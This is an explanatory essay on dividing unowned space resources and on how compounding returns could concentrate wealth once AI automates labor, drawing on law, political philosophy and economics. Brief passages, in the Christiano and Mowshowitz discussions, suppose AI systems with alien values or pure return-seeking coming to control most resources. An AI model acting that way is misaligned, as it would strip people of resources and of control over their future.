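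| Equal shares | $59.95 million | $60.45 million | 0.001 |
| Everything to one rich resident who gets there first | $10,000 | $510,000, except the winner, who has $5.995 billion | 0.99 |

None of these rules takes away anything people already own. The second still produces near-perfect equality, because what people own today is so small compared with what nobody owns yet.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

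The main spacefaring countries have all joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, outer space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. A country therefore can't acquire an asteroid by landing on it, or even by mining it for a century. Under Article I, all states are free to explore and use space "on a basis of equality".

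Governments still invoke Article II against each other. Colombia claims the stretch of geostationary orbit above its territory and attached a declaration to the treaty stating that nothing in the text contradicted its rights. The Dutch government's treaty database records Germany's reply that the declaration has no effect on Colombia's obligations, particularly those under Article II.

Because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only national appropriation, some people have argued that private claims are still possible. The usual answer is that a private title is worth little unless a government enforces it, and that enforcing it would amount to national appropriation. Article VI also makes states responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space.

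Extracted resources are a harder case because a company can't own the Moon but might own the ice it digs up there, much as a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. The United States adopted this view in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell the space resources they obtain, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Russia has criticized such laws, and opponents regard them as a way around Article II.

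A United Nations working group is trying to settle the matter with recommended principles. *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities*, by its chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed (2025), puts disputed wording in square brackets, including the word "exclusively" before "peaceful purposes". Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) discusses a possible further principle, on which the members had not reached a common understanding, that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. The group aims for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026).

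Countries that can't mine space have an interest in the result. Iran's UN mission in Vienna (2026) pointed out in July that only a few states can extract space resources, and argued that their use should benefit all humankind. President Trump's November 3 proclamation called space "the province of all humans" and, in apparent conflict with that phrase, open to use and permanent settlement by Americans. Scott Pace, a former White House space official, told Marcia Smith, who covered the proclamation in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (2026), that the first phrase does not make space a global commons in the legal sense.

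The distinction between a place and what comes out of it makes sense for a mine on the Moon, but much less sense for a star. A company that surrounded the Sun with collectors could take all its light without claiming any territory, leaving nothing of value for anyone else. If extraction confers ownership, Article II would do little to stop the first arrivals from taking the solar system. The treaty also lets any party withdraw on a year's notice.

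### Who gets a star that nobody owns

The simplest rule is first possession, under which a thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first. This would set off a race. Forethought warns that settlers might burn much of the energy of the stars they reach just to launch more and faster probes, and that the winners might be people who care only about acquiring more. Nobody knows how much energy the race would waste, because nobody knows how quickly a settler could harvest a star.

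First possession also wouldn't preserve existing proportions, because space resources would go to whoever reached them first. A Swiss pensioner with $2 million is rich by world standards but has no rocket with which to claim them. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space.

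If galaxies were sold, the pensioner could take part. Some people expect shares in AI companies to become exchangeable for moons and galaxies, a view that *On Owning Galaxies* rejects. An unowned galaxy has no seller, so some authority would have to hold an auction and decide who gets the money.

That second decision could matter more than the bidding. Suppose people bid everything they own, about $518 trillion by UBS's count, for 20 billion galaxies, or about $26,000 per galaxy on average. If the auctioneer divided the proceeds equally among 8.2 billion people, each would receive about $63,000. The poor would end up owning most of the Earth, because the rich would have traded their wealth for most of the galaxies. If the proceeds went to the company that built the AI, that company would own nearly everything on Earth.

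Purchase also favors whoever happened to hold the right assets at the right time. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a model that relies on investment in AI companies. One commenter on the paper had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the danger from AI. By the time of the comment, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The commenter objects to giving founders and early investors extra ownership of the universe, partly because of the incentives, since people who ignored the danger would own far more of the future than people who took it seriously.

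Equal shares for everyone alive would avoid this problem, but the rule needs a date and a definition of a person. A baby born the day before the division would get more than two galaxies, while one born the day after would get none. Repeating the division would include later generations but also reward people for multiplying. One reader of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* expects people to clone themselves to collect more shares. The critic suggests counting all clones of one person as a single claimant, which addresses exact copies but not large families.

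Governments might prefer to divide space among states, though Article II would require them to write a new treaty first. An equal split would give each of the 193 members of the United Nations about 100 million galaxies. Tuvalu has around 10,000 people, so each could have 10,000 galaxies, while about 14 Indians would have to share one. Dividing by population would remove this absurdity, but governments would still hold the galaxies, and people living under a dictatorship might never receive their share.

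### Enough, and as good

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that God gave the world to humankind in common, and that a person comes to own a piece of it by working on it. Someone who gathers acorns in a forest, for example, owns the acorns. But Locke added a condition, now known as the Lockean proviso, that there must be "enough, and as good" left for others. He thought that drinking from a river harms nobody because a whole river remains for the next person.

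The American philosopher Robert Nozick accepted a version of the proviso in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but doubted that labor could mark out what a person owns. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The same difficulty arises when a probe reaches one star in a galaxy of 100 billion.

The number of galaxies is finite, although someone who takes one leaves so many others, about 19,999,999,999, that space can look like Locke's river. If everyone wants as much as they can get, the most each person can take while leaving as much for everyone else is an equal share, or about 2.4 galaxies. The strict proviso then amounts to equal division, and it permits more only if some people don't want their share.

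"Enough" is much easier to satisfy than "as good". If people divided the reachable universe in proportion to present wealth, the average adult in UBS's lowest group would still get billions of stars. That is enough for any purpose anybody has today, but it is not as good as the 5 million Milky Ways that each of the richest few would get.

The proviso also becomes hard to satisfy first for the nearest resources. There is only one Sun, and the next star is more than four light-years away. Someone who takes all the sunlight can't justify it by pointing to billions of galaxies that nobody will reach for millions of years. For people alive when the expansion begins, one person taking a large share of the solar system could leave too little for everyone else.

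Eventually the galaxies would run out too. The Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's observation that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years. Our galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Energy use would reach its limit sooner. At the same rate, it would take 111 doublings, or about 11,000 years, to go from today's supply to using all the starlight in the reachable universe. Ships couldn't cross the Milky Way in that time, so growth would have to slow long before then.

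Nozick saw that running out of unclaimed resources threatens even the earliest claims. Suppose Yara claims the last unclaimed galaxy, leaving none for Zoe. Yara has broken the strict proviso. But then whoever claimed the galaxy before hers left Yara with none she could rightfully take, so that claim broke the proviso too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

Nozick weakened the condition to escape this result. Taking something can harm others by removing their chance to own it or by ending their free use of it. His version of the proviso counts only the second kind of harm, and it lets an owner make up for that harm with other benefits. Under this version, nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like, but an owner wrongs no one by farming wild land if the farm feeds people better than the land did before.

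A defender of large claims could argue that claims in space easily satisfy this weaker proviso. No one uses the Andromeda galaxy now, so no one loses the use of it when somebody claims it. Nozick also discusses a medical researcher who creates a drug and will sell it only at a high price. The researcher makes nobody worse off, because the drug would not otherwise exist. A company whose ships first made a galaxy reachable might make the same argument.

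But others can still buy the researcher's ingredients, whereas there is only one Andromeda. If superintelligent AI is widely available, many people could soon send their own ships there, and an owner who kept them out would deprive them of a use they were about to have. Nozick's proviso would probably forbid one person from claiming the whole reachable universe and giving nothing back, but it might allow the claim if that person gave everyone else a moderately comfortable life in return.

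The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Nozick's proviso was too weak. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), he objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with a world in which nobody owns the thing, and ignores other ways people might have owned it. Suppose Ann and Ben can each gather one unit of metal a year from an unowned asteroid. Ann claims the asteroid, organizes the work so that it yields 1,000 units, pays Ben two, and keeps 998. Ben has twice what he had before, so the proviso is satisfied. But Ann has the larger share only because she got there first. If Ben had made the claim and organized the work just as well, he would have the 998. If they had owned the asteroid jointly, he could have held out for about half.

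### Equal ownership of nature

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves and the things they make, such as spaceships. But they think natural resources, such as stars, belong to everyone equally because nobody made them.

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argued that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. On his view, anyone who takes more must pay the difference into a worldwide fund for those who have taken less. The fund would cover land and oil as well as asteroids, so his theory would also change existing claims on Earth. A London homeowner, for example, could owe money for the land under the house, which accounts for much of the house's price.

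Michael Otsuka's *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003) argues that people may take unowned resources only if they leave everyone else able to acquire an equally good share. Shares are equally good if they give their owners the same opportunity for well-being, so someone who needs more resources to live well because of a disability is entitled to more than an equal quantity.

The owners of AI companies might reply that a galaxy nobody can reach is worthless, so its value comes from the technology and not from nature. If reaching a galaxy costs nearly as much as it will ever yield, the raw galaxy is indeed worth very little, and Steiner's fund would be nearly empty. But if cheap machines can copy themselves from local materials and do all the work, most of the value comes from the galaxy itself, which nobody made. Left-libertarians would therefore have more to share out as AI automates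 more of the expansion.

Nozick's followers would answer that even if nobody made a resource, it doesn't follow that everybody owns it. It might equally follow that nobody owns it until somebody puts it to use. Abundance doesn't settle this old disagreement, which matters more in space than on Earth because almost everything useful on Earth has had an owner for generations.

### Better off than what

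These theories matter to the larger argument because they supply different baselines. If the baseline is what people have today, nearly any division of space is a Pareto improvement, because the test rejects a division only if somebody loses something they already hold, and nobody holds any stars yet. In the town, even the rule that gives everything to one rich resident passes, because the other 99 keep what they had.

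If the baseline is an equal claim to whatever nobody owns, each resident of the town starts with a right to $59.94 million of the new wealth. Dividing it in proportion to existing holdings then makes 90 of the 100 residents worse off, since each ends up with $10 million. In the real world, everyone with below-average wealth would get less than an equal share.

To see why the difference isn't just verbal, suppose three sisters inherit $3 million in equal parts, but only the eldest knows about it. She keeps $2.9 million and gives the others $50,000 each as a present. They are delighted, and richer than they were the day before, but she has still robbed them of $950,000 each. If all the money had been hers, the same presents would have been generous. The sisters' bank balances before and after are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether she was robbing her sisters or being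 generous.

The moral argument needs an answer, though Drexler's prediction about incentives doesn't. When the argument's defenders say that everybody gains, they compare the future with a present in which nobody owns the stars, and they assume that people who have no title to something have no claim on it. That may be correct, but Steiner and Otsuka deny it, and a thousandfold expansion doesn't make either side more likely to be right.

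### A share in return for the risk

One argument for a universal claim doesn't depend on who owns nature. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to stay neutral between political philosophies and ask how superintelligence should change people's existing priorities. They start from the possibility that the technology will kill everyone. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares this risk with the people who build it, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

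Bostrom and colleagues call this requirement "universal benefit". It covers everyone alive at the transition and anyone else the transition could harm. They base it on a broader principle that people endangered by somebody else's project should receive compensation for the risk itself, especially if a disaster could kill them and make later compensation impossible.

They don't say how large the share should be. For example, if the transition carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone and we value each life at $1 million, each person is owed $100,000. The total is about $820 trillion, which is more than all the personal wealth UBS counts, so nobody could pay it in advance. If that wealth grew a thousandfold, the payment would be less than 0.2 percent of it. Such a universal benefit would cost the rich almost nothing and fall far short of equality.

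It does rule out a strictly proportional division. The girl in Azerbaijan probably owns nothing, so her proportional share would be zero, even though she faces the same chance of dying as a billionaire. Anyone who thinks she is owed something accepts a claim that doesn't derive from property.

Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason, which they call "continuity", to respect existing positions. They distinguish "concentration", in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, from "permutation", in which future wealth depends less on present wealth. The town would have permutation without concentration if each resident drew another's name from an urn and received that person's property. The Gini coefficient would stay at 0.75, and a poorer resident's expected holding would rise from $10,000 to $60,000. Residents who favor redistribution would still hardly be satisfied, since they generally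 want less inequality rather than a few poor people trading places with the rich.

Continuity means keeping concentration and permutation no larger than necessary, and preserving enough order for people to make and keep agreements. This counts against first possession, which could give everything to one winner, but it doesn't favor proportional division over equal shares of the new wealth. When the town divides the new wealth equally, inequality falls and nobody changes rank, so neither effect occurs.

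Uncertainty gives people a selfish reason to agree to sharing early. Bostrom and colleagues argue that while nobody knows who will build superintelligent AI, most people would gain from a kind of insurance that redistributes some of the winnings. Suppose each resident of the town has a one-in-100 chance of capturing all the new wealth. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, that chance is worth about 0.06 to a poorer resident, while a guaranteed equal share is worth 3.78. Agreement becomes hard to reach once somebody has good reason to expect to win.

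### Claims that people can sell

The computer scientist Mark Miller and others at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies future technologies, have discussed an arrangement called Inheritance Day, in which people keep what they own and everyone alive gets an equal share of unclaimed space. It matches the second row of the town's table, at least until people start trading.

*Iterate the Game* helps explain the appeal of dividing unclaimed space equally. The Foresight Institute wants rules that future people will prefer to keep, because working within them is worth more than a chance to overthrow them. Someone with an equal share of unclaimed space has a large stake in the system, even if they own nothing else. But the chapter prescribes no formula and leaves property rights in space to future negotiations, with "no single unambiguous path ahead".

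The AI Futures Project's scenario includes tradable claims to galaxies. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, it also sets aside 10 percent of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. A supplement to the scenario discusses a possible waiting period before anyone may sell, though it describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses the option of handing out resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium.

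The critic would leave much more for later, allocating only the space within 1,000 light-years at first and each further shell of 1,000 light-years in a separate round. By Ord's estimate of the reachable distance, this would take about 16.5 million rounds. People could correct a mistake made in one round before the next round began. The critic would also forbid people from selling the resources that determine how long they live.

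This proposal stems from the fear that most people would sell. The critic recalls that after the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply. Within a decade, these voluntary trades had left a few people in control of the companies.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's announcement on the Alignment Forum, doubts that the same thing would happen with galaxies. Giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would flood the market with capital, and there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Some owners would hold on for personal reasons, such as wanting new forms of life to worship them.

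The same commenter thinks widespread ownership would be a problem too, because large parts of the universe would go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another participant replies that the scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere, and that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than fighting over whose values should win. A third worries that believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful forever, which would prevent the gradual change of mind that makes toleration easier.

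Whether people would sell their claims depends heavily on when they get the chance. If the richest 1 percent own 37 percent of today's wealth and spent all of it on other people's claims, they could offer about $24,000 per person. That is twelve times what the average adult in UBS's lowest group owns, and many would surely accept. Russians sold their vouchers under similar pressure, when inflation was destroying their savings. But $24,000 is less than a week's income for a citizen receiving the scenario's $1.6 million annual dividend.

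A waiting period would therefore protect people from selling while they are poor, but it would also give buyers time to get richer. If the fortunes of the richest 1 percent had grown a thousandfold by the time sales began, they could offer $24 million each, equal to fifteen years of dividends.

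## How compounding returns widen the gap

If people divided space in proportion to what they own now, their shares would match today's proportions only at first. Each holding would then grow at its own rate, and even a small difference in rates would eventually matter more than the original division.

### Equal and unequal growth

A holding that grows at a constant rate g will be worth

W(t) = W(0) × e^(gt)

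after t years, where W(0) is its starting value and e is about 2.718. If two holdings grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same while the absolute gap explodes. In the hypothetical town, a richer resident owns 51 times as much as a poorer one. If both holdings grow at 5 percent a year, the ratio after a century is still 51, but the gap has gone from $500,000 to $74 million.

If the rates differ, the ratio itself grows exponentially:

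W₁(t) / W₂(t) = (W₁(0) / W₂(0)) × e^((g₁ − g₂)t).

A difference of one percentage point in annual growth multiplies the ratio between two holdings by 2.7 in a century and by about 22,000 in a millennium. The table shows what happens in the town if the ten richest residents' holdings grow at 5 percent a year and everyone else's at 4 percent.

| Years | Each poorer resident | Each richer resident | Ratio | Share of the ten richest |
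|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $510,000 | 51 | 85% |
| 100 | $546,000 | $76 million | 139 | 94% |
| 200 | $30 million | $11 billion | 377 | 98% |
| 300 | $1.6 billion | $1.7 trillion | 1,024 | 99% |

Everyone becomes extremely rich, yet the combined share of the ninety poorer residents falls from 15 percent to less than 1 percent. Starting from equality wouldn't prevent such a gap. If two people began with the same amount but one's holdings grew one percentage point a year faster, that person would have 51 times as much as the other after about 390 years.

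If someone has no wages and pays no taxes, their holdings grow at the rate of return minus the fraction of the holdings they spend each year. Suppose one person reinvests 90 percent of their investment income and another reinvests 80 percent. At a 5 percent return, their holdings grow at 4.5 and 4 percent, and the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.6 in a century. At a 50 percent return, their holdings grow at 45 and 40 percent, and the ratio rises much faster, by a factor of about 150 in a century.

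But how far the two holdings diverge for a given amount of growth doesn't depend on how fast they grow. By the time the second person's holding has grown a thousandfold, the first person's has grown about 2,400-fold, whether that took twenty years or two hundred. If the second person's holding grew by the same factor as the increase from today's energy supply to the Sun's total output, the ratio between the two holdings would grow 46-fold.

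People's shares can change even when existing claims are honored. A government that wanted everyone to keep their 2026 share would have to continually take from people who saved more and give to people who saved less. Maintaining an equal division would require the same kind of enforcement.

### How scarce labor has held the gap in check

Thomas Piketty made this process famous in his 2013 book on capital, where he argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Readers often reduce his theory to r > g, where r is the return on capital and g is here the growth rate of the whole economy. But r > g alone doesn't widen the gaps between owners, because if they all earn r and spend the same fraction of their wealth, the ratios between their fortunes stay fixed. Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years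 Later*, accepts that large concentrations of wealth also require the rich to save more or earn higher returns. He had found, for example, that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010.

Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past because capital has always needed labor. A bakery with one baker gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth. As owners buy more ovens, each oven earns less, while bakers become harder to find and can ask for higher wages. So when the rich accumulate capital, they lower their own returns and raise the wages of people who own little capital.

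How strong this correction is depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. In the standard formula, with technology held constant,

capital income / labor income is proportional to (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ).

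When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so accumulation shrinks capital's share of total income. The table starts from a capital share of 40 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share with 10 times the capital per worker | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 68% | 95% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 99.9% |

Most of the evidence puts the historical value below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. Capital's share in the developed world has stayed between 20 and 40 percent while the amount of machinery multiplied. This is harder to explain if machines can easily replace people than if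 the economy needs both and inventors keep finding ways to save labor because it is the bottleneck.

Piketty pointed to a counterexample in mid-twentieth-century Britain and France. Capital was then unusually scarce relative to output, so its share of income should have risen if σ were below 1, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation of capital may explain this. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argued that the anomaly disappears after correcting for depreciation and the prices of capital goods and excluding housing. One exception in two countries is weak evidence against so many direct estimates.

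Piketty now puts more weight on politics. In his 2025 article, he describes a movement toward equality since the late eighteenth century and credits it to revolts, trade unions, progressive taxes and public education. He insists that inequality "is not economic or technological". If he is right, full automation would not by itself determine how unequal people become. But some of these pressures, such as union action, worked because employers needed workers.

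### When machines replace workers

Under full automation, a bakery that buys a tenth oven can also buy a machine to do the baker's work. Adding capital no longer makes labor scarce, so it no longer has to lower returns and raise wages, and that correction to inequality stops. Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty is probably right about the future, though he was wrong about the past.

Wages can rise even as labor's share of output falls. In the table's third row, where σ is 2, a thousandfold increase in capital per worker would raise total output about 175-fold. Labor's share would fall from 60 percent to less than 5 percent, but wages would still rise about 13-fold because total output would be so much larger. If capital and labor were perfect substitutes, wages wouldn't rise at all.

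To estimate the effect on incomes, Trammell and Patel start with the American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mixture of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. But people hold different mixtures. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, usually the family home, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. Most of its price reflects the building itself or its closeness to other people, not the land. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

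Company stock is likely to gain much more from automation, and its ownership is far more concentrated. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel calculate a coefficient of 0.9 by assuming that everyone within each wealth group owns the same amount, and they think the true figure is well above that. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an example, not a forecast, of where the coefficient for income might settle after full automation.

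Even a coefficient of 0.95 would stay constant only if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect saving and returns to differ. The rich have tended to save more, and some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can afford. The public is also shut out of private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now, perhaps because outsiders find it hard to value companies whose main asset is secret technology.

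In a later interview with Patel, Trammell seemed less worried about access to investments. He guessed that small investors would find it easier to buy a piece of the whole economy, partly because AI could cut the cost of listing a company on the stock market. He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. Wider access would bring people's returns closer together, but they would still save at different rates. Trammell argued in the same interview that those who never tire of accumulating will end up with most of the wealth.

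Poor countries would lose a way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely because imported equipment and know-how made their underused workers more productive. If production no longer depends on workers, income per person will depend roughly on how much capital each country had to begin with. Countries with oil or minerals might do better, but Trammell and Patel put the natural resource share of world income at only about 5 percent, and foreigners own a large part of the developing world's resources.

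### An early version, from 2014

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described much of this more than a decade earlier, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). He begins with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources this year also controls whatever those resources produce next year. Some owners invest everything and others spend part of what they have. The spenders' share shrinks until the most patient owners hold nearly everything, and from then on the distribution hardly changes. In such a world, someone who received 1 percent of all resources could keep 1 percent for a very long time.

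The model obviously fails to describe the present, and Christiano lists four reasons, each of which machine intelligence might reverse.

| Why a 1 percent share doesn't last today | What machine intelligence could change |
|---|---|
| The next generation may not share the owner's values. | Owners can choose the values of the machines they build. |
| Most income goes to wages, so 1 percent of capital brings in only about 0.3 percent of world output. | Whoever owns 1 percent of the capital also owns about 1 percent of the machine workforce. |
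| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. | Machines might win political representation and support their owners' values. |
| Owners die, and the managers who succeed them have aims of their own. | A machine that shares the owner's values can manage the fortune indefinitely. |

Christiano calls the result plausible but far from certain, and he makes no claim about whether it would be good. He tracks which values control resources rather than which people do, so a fortune that passes to a stranger with the same aims doesn't count as a transfer. He worries most that machines with alien values might get a large share of the total just as the distribution becomes hard to change.

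In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that growing inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions as "basic math", but he sees no reason why the winners should be human. If AIs may own property, the best returns will go to AIs that pursue returns, and AIs don't need to spend money on food or holidays. Even if everyone obeys the law, the human share could shrink toward zero.

### Who inherits the future

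Trammell and Patel name four traits of the people whose share will grow if nobody intervenes. These people start out richest, save the most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, and are the most willing and able to bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

The Kelly rule tells an investor how much to risk if they want to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time, and an investor can repeat it as often as they like. Risking more raises the average winnings, but wealth compounds by multiplication, so one large loss can cancel several gains. For someone who stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time, the typical growth rate per round is

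0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

This is greatest when f is 0.2, the Kelly stake.

| Part of wealth staked | Average gain per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.4% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first loss |

After 1,000 rounds, the typical Kelly investor has about 160 times as much as the typical investor who stakes 10 percent. The investor who stakes half has a higher average, but only because a few extremely lucky runs make up for all the others, which end in near-ruin. Trammell and Patel report a general version of this result. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, and at least some people invest in a Kelly-like way, the probability that the Kelly-like investors own at least any given fraction of the world's wealth, short of all of it, approaches 1 over time.

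Someone with the logarithmic utility that Drexler assumes would follow the Kelly rule anyway. A person with linear values would stake everything on every favorable bet and almost certainly go bust, but they also have a strong motive to save, because they never run out of uses for more wealth. If such people learned to limit their risks enough to avoid ruin, they could come to own a large part of the future, and the assumption of diminishing returns would then be least accurate for the largest owners.

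Commitment matters because fortunes have often ended when somebody spent them. In the interview, Trammell calls such events "dissipation shocks", which include foundations giving their money away and heirs squandering it. Without wages, a family that spent its capital could hardly ever recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect people to use trusts more to stop their descendants from spending quickly. American foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

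People who aren't rich would need luck to catch up. Trammell and Patel advise them to save early, invest in the right private companies and take unusually large risks. They concede that most who try this will go broke.

### Forces that could hold shares together

Equal returns keep the ratios between people's wealth fixed only if those people also save at the same rate. The No Set Gauge essay predicted that equally good AI advice would freeze everyone's share, but good advice can't make everyone equally patient. An adviser may also be more useful to a client who wants to build wealth slowly than to one who wants to spend it on luxuries.

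Alexander's response, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, lists several reasons to doubt the prediction. One is that heirs divide fortunes. If each generation has four children and divides its wealth equally among them, each person's share after two generations is a sixteenth of the original fortune, before growth. With 30 years between generations, that equals a loss of 4.6 percent a year. This would cancel most of a 5 percent return but make little difference to a 50 percent one, which would multiply the fortune more than three million times before each division. Artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children, but Alexander doubts that this would change much, because some of the rich wouldn't split their fortunes this way and great fortunes would remain. If people stop dying, there may also be no inheritances to divide.

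His most interesting suggestion is that the widest gap might open between generations. Suppose two people save the same amount every year at a 5 percent return, but one starts a century before the other. After both have saved for a long time, the earlier saver has about 150 times as much, and the later one can never close the gap by saving at the same rate. Alexander imagines a thousandfold annual return in the first years after superintelligence and a universal income of $50,000. Someone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next $50,000 payment.

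A guaranteed income could make people save less. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, describes a study of the United States which found that Social Security and Medicare appear to have weakened the incentive to save among the bottom 90 percent, and so to have increased the concentration of wealth. This doesn't mean the recipients were worse off, since people who can count on a pension and health care have less need to save.

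In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) criticizes the model behind Trammell and Patel's forecast. He accepts that capital's share of income may rise if machines replace labor more easily, but he thinks Trammell and Patel jump from a rising share to one of 100 percent. Labor's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task or if capital kept accumulating without limit relative to labor.

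Capital can accumulate without limit only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss in value and pay savers for waiting, however many machines already exist. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. If savers also want 3 percent for waiting, a new machine must earn 33 percent a year. Rapid progress makes machines better substitutes for labor, but it also raises the return they must earn. Albrecht thinks capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent, and that a tax on capital along the way would eventually lower wages.

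Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel's extreme case needs more than easy substitution. But he measures inequality by how income is divided between workers and owners, which he admits is a big assumption, and his model doesn't show how owners diverge from one another. Even if capital's share of income stopped at 70 percent, the most patient savers could still buy out everyone else. If one person owned all the capital and everyone else earned equal wages, the Gini coefficient for income would be about 0.70, below 0.95 but above South Africa's record of 0.63. Albrecht's scenario leaves most people with an income to live on, but it doesn't prevent ownership from concentrating.

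The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and appeared with Trammell in Patel's interview, gives another reason why labor might keep its value. People may want some things because a human provides them. In one of his experiments, people would pay much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by an AI. When he told them there were 500 copies, they offered a lot less for the human's print but the same amount for the AI's. If people get enough machine-made goods and spend their extra money on nurses, teachers and artists, wages could remain a large part of income.

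Trammell expects otherwise, though he thinks it could go either way. A Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that future people would tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Imas also questions whether many people want wealth for its own sake, since tycoons have usually ended up buying things and building libraries. But he has no answer to the point that a few exceptions might suffice if wealth becomes concentrated enough.

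### Where growth must slow

None of these exponential curves can continue forever, because nothing travels faster than light. A civilization expanding in every direction at light speed fills a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, the time since expansion began. Its volume is therefore proportional to t³ and grows at a rate of 3/t. That is 3 percent a year after 100 years, 0.3 percent after 1,000 years, and 0.0003 percent after a million years.

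According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), McInnes named this the "light cage limit" in 2002 and expected a civilization that hit it to either collapse or restrain its growth. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when the limit would take effect if energy use kept growing from today's level at various rates.

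| Annual growth in energy use | Years until people use the Sun's whole output | Years until the frontier must move at light speed | Radius at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,100 | 4,400 | 300 light-years |
| 3% | 1,000 | 1,300 | 100 light-years |
| 15% | 200 | 240 | 20 light-years |

Faster growth reaches the limit sooner and much closer to Earth. None of these dates is near enough to matter to someone alive today with an ordinary lifespan, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that physical limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century. Even at 30 percent a year, growth could continue for about 110 years under Nachtrieb and Smith's formula. People might also learn to get more value from each unit of energy. But Hanson, in a passage in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, expects useful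 innovation to end "soon" by cosmological standards too.

As growth slows, natural resources replace labor as the bottleneck. Trammell and Patel presume that the natural resource share of income, now about 5 percent, will rise toward 100 percent as technology approaches its limits. The initial allocation of the stars would then matter more than ownership of the factories.

Shares could keep diverging after growth stopped, as long as people could trade their claims. Suppose Mira and Tom each own 50 stars in a region with no room to expand. Mira lives on part of what her stars yield. Tom spends more than his stars yield and covers the difference by selling Mira 1 percent of his remaining stars every year. After a century he has about 18 stars, and after a millennium about 0.002 of a star.

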